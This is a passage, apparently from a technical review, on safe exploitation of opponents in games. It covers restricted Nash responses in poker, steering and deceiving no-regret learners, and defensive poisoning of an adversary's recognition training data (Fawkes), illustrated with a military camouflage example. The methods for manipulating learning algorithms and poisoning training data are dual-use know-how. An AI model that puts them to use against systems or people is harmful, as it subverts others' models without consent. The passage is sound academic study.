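| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if the model is right | Loss to constant paper | Loss to constant scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even play | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% blend | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.1 |
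| Best 0.1-safe strategy | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The best 0.1-safe strategy moves probability from scissors, the worst move against the model, to paper, the best one. It can lose 0.1 to constant paper as well as to constant scissors. The adversary cannot play both at once, so its worst case is the same as the blend's, but its gain is twice as large.

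### Restricted Nash response

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly was impractical in large games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed the restricted Nash response in 2007 as a practical alternative. They change the game so that the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can play freely otherwise, then find an equilibrium of the changed game. When *p* is 0, the model has no effect and the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium strategy. When *p* is 1, the result is a best response to the model. In between, the defender's strategy maximises:

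*p* × (payoff against the model) + (1 − *p*) × (worst-case payoff)

Every restricted Nash response is also the best ε-safe strategy when ε is the response's own exploitability. If another strategy were no more exploitable but did better against the model, its first term would be higher and its second term at least as high. It would therefore do better in the changed game, so the original strategy could not have been the solution.

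In the rock-paper-scissors example, each extra 0.1 of exploitability adds 0.05 to the gain until the defender no longer plays scissors at all. This is worth doing when 0.05 × *p* is greater than 0.1 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 2/3. Going on to play only paper adds another 0.083 to the gain but 0.667 to the risk, which is worth doing only when *p* is above 8/9:

| Probability *p* | Restricted Nash response | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
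|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Even play | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The 0.1-safe strategy appears only when *p* is exactly 2/3, where it ties with several others. In a game this small, the defender would do better to set ε directly.

The same method applies to the original camouflage table. Suppose the defender models the classifier as fixed, and the worst case is an adversary with other sensors. Restricted movement guarantees 50, so its exploitability is 0. Decoys guarantee 40 and camouflage 20, so their exploitabilities are 10 and 30. The defender should restrict movement if *p* is below 0.4, use decoys if *p* is between 0.4 and about 0.44, and use camouflage if *p* is higher.

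### What the poker experiments found

Johanson and colleagues tested their method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they grouped similar hands to reduce it to about 6.5 billion. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand.

They built models of seven poker programs from how often each program took each action, typically over 5 million hands. For each model they calculated an approximate best response and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100 millibets. They then played every response against all seven programs and against a near-equilibrium program. In this table, "others" is the average against the seven programs that the response was not designed for:

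| Program modelled | Best response: against it | Best response: others | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: others | Near-equilibrium: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |
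| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 | 17 |

The best responses won large amounts from weak programs but lost on average to the others. Even A60, which a good response could beat by more than 2,000 millibets a hand, beat every best response designed for a different program. The restricted responses won less from the weakest programs but won on average against the others. When the researchers varied *p*, they found that giving up a small amount of winnings against the model often made a response much less exploitable.

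The near-equilibrium program, however, averaged between 46 and 62 millibets against the same "others". This was more than the restricted response in every row, although the difference was small in the last three. A defender with the wrong model would therefore have done better to ignore it.

A slightly outdated model was much less of a problem. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239. A defender using a restricted response could hope for a similar result when the adversary makes small updates to its classifier, because such a response relies more on weaknesses that related versions share.

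In a final test, an adaptive player chose among four responses according to how well each was doing. It faced two competition programs that the researchers had not used to build the responses. With restricted responses it won more than the near-equilibrium program did, but with best responses it did poorly. This was more realistic than playing against known programs, but it involved only two opponents.

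### When the evidence is thin or one-sided

These results depended on millions of observed hands. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed that a restricted response can fit a poor model too closely. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the strategies more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. A million games of the opponent playing against itself did not help either, because the opponent never reached many situations in those games and the researchers had to guess what it would do there.

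Their solution, the data-biased response, uses a separate value of *p* for each decision. If *n* is the number of times the defender has seen the opponent make that decision, one version sets:

*p* = *p*ₘₐₓ × *n* / (*n* + 1)

The defender does not rely on the model for a decision it has never observed. After one observation, *p* is half its maximum, and after nine it is 90%. This version avoided the overfitting, as did a similar one in which *p* rises in equal steps until the tenth observation. The second version was useful even with self-play data. In the camouflage example, a defender that has often seen how the classifier treats striped trucks by day, but never at night, could rely on its model by day and plan for the worst at night.

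Counting observations is not enough if the adversary's behaviour affects which ones the defender gets. Suppose that enemy drones attack 40% of painted trucks, that half of the attacked crews return, and that all the other crews return. The defender can question only the 80% of crews who return. Crews who were attacked and returned are 20% of the total, so the defender estimates an attack rate of 25%, and more reports would only make it more confident in that wrong estimate.

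Poker has the same problem, because a player who folds does not show their cards. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, Guo (2026) proves that confidence intervals built from revealed hands alone can miss the true value almost every time. Guo proposes playing some hands in a way that reveals the missing information, while keeping each of those hands within a limit on worst-case loss. Against a simulated opponent that folded too often in the last betting round, this raised the gain the player could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692 after a million hands. Similarly, the truck owner could fit transmitters that report an attack even when the crew cannot.

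### Relying on the model more as evidence accumulates

A fixed ε is too cautious once a model has proved accurate, and too generous while it keeps failing. McCracken and Bowling therefore update ε after every round:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + *f*(*t* + 1) + (expected payoff in round *t* − safe payoff)

The expected payoff is calculated from the defender's mixed strategy and the adversary's actual move. Gains increase the amount the defender can risk later, and losses reduce it. The small bonus *f*(*t*) lets the defender start taking risks. In rock-paper-scissors, setting *f*(*t*) to 1/*t* limits the total expected loss over 1,000 rounds to about 7.5 points, however badly the model does.

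They tested this with 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. Adding the rule significantly improved the scores of 15. Four scored slightly worse, but none significantly so. Safe play alone was a poor way to win the tournament, since a player that chose at random came 20th out of 25.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a stricter approach by Ganzfried and Sandholm, in which a player risks only "gifts", the value an opponent has already given away through mistakes. The player's expected total therefore never falls below that of safe play, even in a short match. But in rock-paper-scissors, a defender using this approach could never depart from playing the three moves with equal probability, because that strategy averages zero against every opponent and so never receives a gift.

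Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine restricted responses with a check on exploitability before each change of strategy:

1. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation.
2. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the confidence interval lies more than 0.1 away from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the interval.
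3. It calculates responses to this cautious model, trying higher values of *p* a step at a time.
4. It calculates each response's exploitability exactly, and uses only a response within a limit that the user has set.

They tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with six cards and two betting rounds. Half of its 24 opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium almost everywhere. The limit on exploitability was 0.15 chips a hand:

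| Method | Average gain over equilibrium (chips a hand) | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Half best response to the model, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.14 |
| Equilibrium until a test confirms a profit, then best response | 0.034 | Not calculated |

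The gains are for the last fifth of an 800-hand match. Li and Huang emphasise that their program gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing method in the last row, but the fixed restricted response gained nearly as much as their program and also stayed within the limit. That method does not enforce the limit, however, and on a smaller set of opponents a fixed *p* of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.25. The plain mixture gained slightly more than Li and Huang's program but exceeded the limit nearly fourteenfold.

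The program's caution made it slow to act. After 800 hands it had acted against only one of the 12 slightly flawed opponents, and after 5,000 hands against seven. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes that a best response could have exploited for at least 1.3 chips a hand. The program gained nothing from these mistakes in 800 hands because the situations where they occurred came up too rarely.

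### Programs that learn to exploit opponents

Two other projects from 2026 train a neural network to recognise an opponent's habits and respond to them without calculating a new strategy during play. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains its network in two stages. The network first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then learns to imitate best responses, while training pulls it more strongly towards equilibrium against opponents that are harder to exploit.

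Against 12 opponents in Leduc hold'em, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand more than equilibrium play did. Its advantage was 0.821 against one extremely aggressive opponent, and without that opponent the average falls to about 0.04. Against an opponent that called too often, it did 0.171 worse than equilibrium play, perhaps because it bluffed and the opponent rarely folded.

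*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) extends the design of AlphaHoldem, an existing poker program, with a network that processes complete records of earlier hands. The researchers trained the new program against strong opponents, its own past versions and deliberately weak players. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from weak players, compared with 0.5 for a baseline trained in AlphaHoldem's way. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 against familiar weak players and from 1.16 to 0.52 against new ones. This is good evidence that it adapts to its opponents. In the even simpler Kuhn poker, it won 0.38 from familiar weak players, compared with 0.03 for the baseline. However, almost all the weak players used a fixed strategy.

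Both projects support their claims about safety with matches against an equilibrium player. StratFormer did only 0.05 big blinds a hand worse than equilibrium play in that match, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even. An equilibrium player does not look for weaknesses to punish, so these matches do not show how either system would do against an opponent that does. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even on average against an equilibrium player but loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

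Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, provide a harder test by comparing several methods in Leduc, including StratFormer and their own program. They measured the change in average payoff relative to a near-equilibrium strategy:

| Method | Against weak opponents | Against the worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | +0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.042 | 0.058 |
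| Data-biased response | +0.049 | −0.054 | 0.064 |
| StratFormer | +0.066 | −0.045 | 0.052 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 |

SafeAdapt-Poker has a budget for how far it can depart from the near-equilibrium strategy over a session. Before each departure, it estimates the risk and how useful the same budget might be later. In a test where the best opportunities came late, it still had enough budget for 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that didn't consider later opportunities. A defender with a countermeasure that works only a few times faces a similar choice about when to use it.

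### What carries over from poker

A poker program can calculate exploitability because the rules specify every move the opponent could make and what each outcome is worth. A defender facing an intelligence algorithm may know neither. Suppose the defender in the camouflage example doesn't know about the adversary's other sensors. The defender's table then has only two columns, for a fixed and a retrained classifier. Decoys guarantee 55 in that table, the most any strategy can, so their calculated exploitability is zero. Adding the missing column for the other sensors raises it to 10. Li and Huang's check would have the same limitation, because it searches only the moves in its model of the game.

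Poker is also zero-sum. In games that are not, the defender can still calculate its own worst case without knowing the adversary's aims. But planning for that worst case may be far too cautious when the adversary would lose a lot by hurting the defender. An equilibrium strategy is less cautious, but it loses its guarantee in these games, as the camouflage game with costs showed.

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a compromise for such games. The adversary tries to hurt the defender as much as possible with some probability, and otherwise pursues its own interests. The first case can also stand for an adversary that values the outcomes differently from how the defender thinks it does. In an example with three targets to guard, the best strategy changes as this probability rises:

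| Probability of a purely hostile adversary | Chance of guarding each target | Defender's worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.314 | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 0.569 | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

The first strategy is the ordinary equilibrium and the last is maximin. The example is odd because the equilibrium gives the defender an average of only −0.96 even if the adversary plays its equilibrium strategy, and maximin guarantees the same amount against anyone. The defender therefore has no reason to take the extra risk of playing the equilibrium strategy. In the camouflage game with costs, by contrast, maximin gave 50 and the equilibrium gave 60.

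A defender often cannot calculate an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini suggest using the worst-case payoff of the player's existing strategy as the baseline instead. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, similarly argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict, because in complex games even strategies that do not try to exploit anyone are exploitable. An army could apply this by asking whether a new paint scheme would leave it worse off than its present methods if the classifier differed from the forecast. That question is easier to answer than how far the scheme is from perfect safety, but it still requires a list of what the adversary might do.

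### An adversary that feigns a weakness

The adversary may behave predictably on purpose to draw out a response it can punish. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it could play rock half the time while the defender is still playing evenly, and lose nothing on average. Once the defender switches to always playing paper, the adversary loses 0.25 a round by continuing the feint but wins 1 a round by changing to scissors. Ten rounds of scissors therefore recover the losses from 40 rounds of feigning. The 0.1-safe strategy limits exploitability, which makes the trick both less damaging and less profitable. Against it, the adversary loses 0.05 a round by feigning and wins 0.1 a round by punishing, so ten rounds of punishment recover the losses from only 20 rounds of feigning.

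Li and Huang tested their program against an opponent that showed a serious weakness until the program responded, then switched to the most damaging reply. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand over the match, compared with 1.25 for the same program without a limit on exploitability. Hu and colleagues ran a similar test and measured how long each method took to become profitable again after the switch. SafeAdapt-Poker took about 12 hands, and a method that only counted the opponent's actions took 42.

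In these tests, the stakes did not depend on whether the opponent had finished its feint. The owners of a classifier, however, could let painted trucks pass for weeks and attack only when a large convoy relied on the paint. If the defender limits its loss to 0.1 per truck, it risks losing 0.2 trucks in a convoy of two and 20 in a convoy of 200. To limit the total loss to *L* trucks in a convoy of *N*, it has to set the per-truck limit, ε, no higher than *L*/*N*. The defender then relies least on its model in the largest convoys, although an accurate model would be most valuable there.

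## Adversaries whose algorithms keep learning

If an adversary keeps learning, a fixed model of its behaviour soon goes out of date, but the way it learns may be more stable. If a classifier's owners retrain it every month on all the images they have collected, the defender can predict roughly how each new version will differ from the last. The defender can also influence the change, because the way it paints its trucks determines what is in the images. The theory of such contests uses a repeated game in which one player, the learner, follows an updating rule that the other player knows.

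### Learning regret

Learning regret is how much worse a learning algorithm has done than the best single fixed action would have done:

Learning regret = highest total payoff of any one action − the learner's total payoff

Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed. If an adversary would have scored 300 more points by never retraining its classifier, its regret is 300, even though the defender might have used different paint against a classifier that never changed.

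A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round falls towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the other player does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why the most obvious rule, "follow the leader", fails this test. The learner takes the action with the highest total payoff so far, so an opponent who can predict the choice can make that action pay 0 and every other action pay 1. After *n* rounds the learner has earned nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned *n*/2 or more. The same trick defeats any rule that doesn't randomise.

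Exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, chooses action *a* with probability:

*P*(*a*) = (1 + ε)^*U*(*a*) / Σ_b (1 + ε)^*U*(*b*)

*U*(*a*) is the total payoff action *a* would have earned so far, where each round's payoff is between 0 and 1, and ε controls the speed of learning. With a well-chosen ε, the average regret per round after *n* rounds with *k* actions is at most 2√(ln *k* / *n*). For three actions, this bound is 0.066 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0066 after 100,000.

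Exponential weights is also a mean-based algorithm, meaning it rarely takes an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. This makes it slow to switch actions when payoffs change, which a defender can exploit.

A no-swap-regret algorithm has to pass a separate test for each action the learner takes. In the rounds where the adversary kept its old classifier, no other action would have done noticeably better on average, and the same is true of the rounds where it retrained. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is also a no-regret algorithm, but many no-regret algorithms fail this stricter test.

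### What a defender can secure

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a player who knows the payoffs can average almost its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The player repeats its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is clearly the learner's best. Any other response then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose other responses in only a small share of the rounds. The proof requires that no mixture of the learner's other actions always does at least as well as the desired response.

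In the camouflage game with costs, the Stackelberg value is 67.5, and the defender approaches it by using camouflage just under one time in ten and decoys otherwise. Suppose the adversary's algorithm has a total regret of at most 100 points over 1,000 rounds. If the defender uses camouflage 9% of the time, the adversary loses only 0.5 points a round by retraining rather than keeping its classifier, so it could retrain in up to 200 rounds. With 5% camouflage, it loses 2.5 points a round and could retrain in at most 40. Allowing for that much retraining, the defender does better with the more cautious 5% mixture, averaging about 65.8 compared with about 64.4 at 9%.

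A defender can also commit more easily against a learning adversary. The algorithm learns from the defender's past actions, so the defender doesn't need to make a promise believable and only has to keep acting the way it wants the algorithm to predict.

Deng and colleagues also found three cases in which the defender cannot beat its Stackelberg value in the long run. One is a constant-sum game, in which the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret learner does almost as well as the best fixed response to the defender's overall mix of moves, so the defender gets no more than its equilibrium payoff.

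The adversary may instead be a no-swap-regret learner. Each action it takes is then nearly a best response to the defender's average mix of moves in the rounds where it takes that action. The defender therefore gets about what it would have gotten by committing to that mix, which is at most the Stackelberg value.

The remaining case is a learner with only two actions. Replacing every use of one action with the other is then the same as always playing the other, so a learner with no regret also has no swap regret.

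The camouflage game belongs with this last case, because adding sensors is never better than retraining for either side. For example, the defender could use decoys for 900 rounds and then camouflage for 100. An adversary that chooses by past totals would keep its old classifier throughout, because the totals for keeping it and for retraining do not become equal until the last round, when both reach 32,500. The defender averages 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 90 = 67.5, which is the Stackelberg value. Using decoys for the first 900 rounds therefore gains the defender nothing over mixing the two countermeasures in the same proportions from the start.

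### Beating a mean-based learner

With three actions, a mean-based learner can do much worse. In this game from Deng and colleagues, each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the learner's. The 0.1 replaces a small variable in the original.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The defender wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which is worth 2. It cannot get this by committing to a fixed mix of moves. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the defender gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whether the learner plays Left or Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

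Now suppose that the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and that the learner always takes the action with the best past total. The defender plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500:

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's choice | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Changes to Right | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right until the end | About 900 |

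The defender averages about 0.9 a round. Mid is the best response from round 501 on, but its losses in the first half keep its total below Right's until the game ends.

The learner finishes with a total of about 0, the most that any single action would have earned. Its learning regret is therefore about zero, and its owners would see nothing wrong if they checked only that. But its swap regret is large, because Mid would have earned 450 points in the 450 rounds where the learner played Right.

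A real no-regret algorithm randomises, so it follows the totals less closely. Against exponential weights tuned for 1,000 rounds, the same plan earns only about 0.26 a round, though this approaches 0.9 as the game gets longer.

The defender also needs to know roughly when the game will end. By round 1,000, Left is 450 points behind and would need 4,500 more rounds of Top to catch up. The learner would play Right for most of that time, and the defender would lose 2 points each time it did. The plan is also dangerous against a learner with no swap regret, which would change to Mid soon after round 550. The defender could then lose nearly 900 points instead of winning them.

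To plan such a campaign in general, the defender needs to track only the gaps between the totals of the learner's actions, which are enough to predict a mean-based learner's next move. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, calculated the most that a player could earn against any no-regret learner. That limit may be optimistic, because they reached it with a specially designed learner, and in some games no mean-based learner lets the player earn as much.

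This line of research began with auctions, when Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can extract nearly all the value of its goods from a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar plan against UCB, an algorithm that favours actions that might plausibly be the best. The leader rewards one of the learner's actions until its average looks good, then changes its own play so that the action is no longer the learner's best choice. The leader makes only legal moves and, unlike someone who poisons training data, never alters the learner's records. The paper does not claim that this plan benefits the leader in every game.

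None of this work tests a military classifier. A classifier trained on all its past images may be similarly slow to adapt, but its owners can fix that by discarding the old images. A defender that suddenly changes tactics also reveals what it was preparing for, which gives the classifier's owners a reason to discard those images.

### When the learner's payoffs are unknown

A defender that knows both sides' payoffs can compute its Stackelberg strategy efficiently, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes. But a defender often knows only its own payoffs, and *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that steering an arbitrary no-regret learner is impossible in that case without further assumptions.

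The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. The defender knows both games but not which one it is playing. For any method the defender uses, some no-regret learner keeps it below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the games. A defender that knew which game it was playing could steer the learner in either, so the difficulty is finding out the learner's payoffs.

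Knowing more about the updating rule can solve this. Suppose each side can see the other's probabilities, and the adversary always shifts towards whatever would have done better against the defender's latest mixture. In the camouflage game, the defender can start by using camouflage half the time, and the adversary shifts towards retraining. The defender then tries 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. At 6.25% the adversary shifts back towards keeping its classifier, so the threshold is between 6.25% and 12.5%. Ten such steps locate it to within about 0.1 percentage points, and the defender can then settle slightly below it.

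Zhang and colleagues prove that this works when each side has two actions. When the learner has more, they analyse a case where the defender knows its exact update formula and step sizes. The defender plays each of its actions many times, observes how the learner's probabilities change, and averages out the noise. In both cases the defender must leave a safety margin, as it did with 5% camouflage above.

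Mean-based learners are easier to manipulate than no-swap-regret learners, but these experiments can take a very long time against them, because each new test has to outweigh the results of the old ones. If each test must last as long as all the previous tests combined, 20 tests take about 500,000 times as long as the first. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which the time needed grows exponentially with the number of actions available to the defender against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner.

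Good intelligence about the payoffs does not entirely remove the problem. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), the player receives correct advice but cannot be sure that it is correct. The learner acts as if it had quite different payoffs, punishing the player whenever the player tries something close to its Stackelberg strategy. This can persuade the player to abandon that strategy, while the learner keeps its own regret low.

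### Several learners at once

The defender's guarantee can also fail when the defender faces two or more learners. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives examples that we can picture as two radars, A and B, each watching north or south. Each radar scores 1 when both watch the same direction and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 1 if A watches north and B south, −1 if A watches south and B north, and 0 if they match. The defender's Stackelberg value is 0, even if the radars settle on the equilibrium worst for the defender.

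The radars could still repeat a cycle in which both watch north, then both watch south, then A watches south while B watches north. The defender averages −1/3, and neither radar has any swap regret. When A watches north, B always does too, and when A watches south, B watches each direction half the time, so A cannot gain by changing either choice. The same reasoning applies to B.

This pattern arises from the radars' shared history, without any agreement between them, and independent random choices could not produce it. Game theorists call such a pattern a correlated equilibrium. D'Andrea proves that the defender can still secure a lower value, calculated by assuming that the learners will settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the defender.

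Several learners can also be easier to manipulate than one. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that an opponent may gain by changing its strategy over time even when every learner it faces has no swap regret. They designed algorithms that together prevent this, so the opponent does as well with one fixed mixed strategy as with any changing plan. The learners need to know each other's payoffs but not the opponent's.

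The algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can avoid this difficulty in general. Learners that could share secret random numbers could avoid it by acting as a single player. Sharing numbers this way might suit one army's radars better than the competing online sellers in the paper's example.

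### Protecting the defender's own learning system

If a defender's own system learns, the adversary may instead be the one planning around the system's updates. As precautions, Hartline's review suggests that the system should randomise and have low swap regret rather than just low regret.

A designer can build a no-swap-regret algorithm from ordinary no-regret ones:

1. The program runs one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action.
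2. In each round, every copy produces its own set of probabilities for the actions.
3. The program finds a set of probabilities that remains the same if it first picks a copy with those probabilities and then picks an action from that copy's output.
4. It draws its action from that set. Each copy then learns from the round's payoffs, weighted by the probability of the action it is responsible for.

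In the game above, the copy responsible for Right would learn mainly from rounds when the system was likely to play Right. Those rounds come after the defender switches to Bottom, so losses from the first half would not keep this copy from quickly learning that Mid has a higher payoff.

This protection slows learning. With *k* actions, the best version of the method has a regret bound √*k* times as large as before, so it needs *k* times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Learning is slower still if the system observes only the payoff of the action it took, as when a truck crew learns how well one paint scheme worked but not how well another would have. The system can correct for this by dividing each observed payoff by the probability of the action and occasionally trying actions at random. With this limited feedback, a standard bound on ordinary regret for three actions and 1,000 rounds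 rises from 0.066 to about 0.15 per round.

Even a small remaining swap regret can let the learner's opponent gain much more than its Stackelberg value. Hartline gives a game in which the learner loses only a small amount, say 0.01, by choosing the action that gives its opponent one point. If the learner's swap regret is still 0.005 a round, the opponent can gain 0.5 a round above its Stackelberg value of 0. Games in which the players have private information or each round has several stages need stronger conditions than low swap regret.

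The defender can check its system for swap regret from a record of the system's choices, without examining the code. Hartline describes such a statistical test for regulators who suspect pricing algorithms of collusion. With high probability, the test passes algorithms at or below a chosen level of regret and fails those above twice that level. Halving the level requires about four times as much data. The test can miss a problem if the regulator does not know a seller's costs, but a defender should know its own costs.

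Low swap regret limits what an adversary can gain by manipulation, but it does not give the defender the best possible result. If both sides in the camouflage game used no-swap-regret algorithms, the defender would average about 60 in the long run, compared with almost 67.5 from commitment. Brown and colleagues found that in almost every game where no pair of fixed choices is stable, at least one side would gain by switching from no-swap-regret learning to its Stackelberg strategy.

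### Misleading a defender who is learning where to commit

Before committing to a strategy, a defender may test several to see how the adversary responds. An adversary that expects this can give false responses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example of one guard and two targets. If an attack succeeds, the adversary gains 3 at target A or 1 at target B, and the defender loses 1 at either. If it fails, neither side gains or loses anything.

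If the adversary responds honestly, the defender guards A three-quarters of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive. The adversary can do better by responding as if A were worth only 1:

| Adversary's behaviour | Guard at A | Guard at B | Target attacked | Adversary's gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 25% | A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Pretends A is worth 1 | 50% | 50% | A | 1.50 | 0.50 |
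| Same pretence, adjusted guarding | 50% | 49% | B | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, one of the adversary's best deceptions always leads the defender to play its maximin strategy. The defender could have computed that strategy without any testing, so it gains nothing from what it learned.

The last row of the table shows their remedy. The defender announces in advance that, whenever its tests suggest a certain split, it will guard B slightly less than that split would. An adversary that keeps up the pretence then has to attack B and earns less than it would have by being honest. More generally, the defender commits in advance to a policy for using whatever it learns. For a finite list of possible adversaries, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best such policy, under which the adversary has no reason to lie.

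In the simulations, ignoring deception usually caused the defender only a small loss. The loss became large when the defender's list of possible adversaries included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the other adversaries could then imitate that one. A military defender could hardly leave such an adversary off its list. The best policy recovered much of the loss, and sometimes nearly all of it.

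The remedy assumes that the adversary keeps up the pretence after the tests. An adversary planning one decisive attack has no reason to keep pretending, and could attack A despite the adjusted guarding and still gain 1.5 on average.

The same deception works in the camouflage game. The adversary can pretend that retraining and extra sensors cost it nothing, adding sensors whenever the defender tests camouflage or decoys. The defender then concludes that restricted movement is best and accepts a score of 50. An adversary with no costs would do equally well with any option against restricted movement, so the real adversary can return to its old classifier without revealing its costs. It scores 50, compared with about 32.5 if the defender had known the true costs.

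Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis beyond security games in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* and showed that an adversary can always compute a nearly optimal set of false payoffs. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) points out that pretending to have exactly opposed interests is not always the best lie in these wider games.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) found that a leader can still gain on average by testing a follower of unknown type, even if the follower plans ahead and can deceive. Earlier work on pricing had suggested that a leader could not learn anything useful from such a follower. The gain does not come only from the leader's power to commit, but the leader has to plan its tests and later strategy together, allowing for the follower's incentive to mislead it.

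## Corrupting the data an adversary trains on

A defender can influence a learning adversary through its ordinary moves or by tampering with the data the adversary's algorithm learns from. In defensive poisoning, the defender alters photographs, drawings or text that it expects the adversary to collect, so that a model trained on them works less well against the defender. This appeals mostly to people who want to publish something but cannot stop others from copying it.

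### Why the defender has to guess

Let *D* be the data the defender will publish and δ the change it makes. *T* is the adversary's training procedure, which turns data into a model, and *E* is that model's error on whatever the defender wants to protect. The defender's problem is:

Choose δ to maximise *E*(*T*(*D* + δ)), subject to size of δ ≤ ρ

The limit ρ keeps the data usable, so an altered portrait, for example, still has to look like the person in it. The defender cannot calculate the error without *T*, which depends on the model, the other training data and any cleaning. The adversary chooses these, usually in secret and often after the defender has changed the data. The defender therefore has to guess, in practice by picking a stand-in model and looking for changes that would mislead it.

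For example, suppose a recognition program reduces each face to one number and gives a new photo the name of the closest stored face. Alice's photos score about 10 and Bob's about 14. Alice alters her online photos so that her stand-in for the adversary's program scores them at 30. If the adversary's program gives the same scores, a street camera's picture of Alice scores 10, and the program names Bob because his 14 is closer than her stored 30. But if the adversary's program scores the altered photos at 11, it still names Alice. It would also name her if the altered photos scored 30 and the closest other person scored 50, so her protection also depends on who else is in the database.

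### Altered photographs and facial recognition

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, built a program of this kind for people who post photos of themselves. They were worried about companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion online photos to train a recognition system. For each photo *x*, Fawkes looks for a change that solves:

Maximise the distance between Φ(*x*) and Φ(*x* + δ), subject to visible change < ρ

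Φ is the stand-in's feature extractor, the part of a recognition program that turns a face into a list of numbers. Fawkes moves these numbers towards those of a very different-looking person, which speeds up the search and avoids extreme values that a tracker (whoever is training the recognition program) could easily spot.

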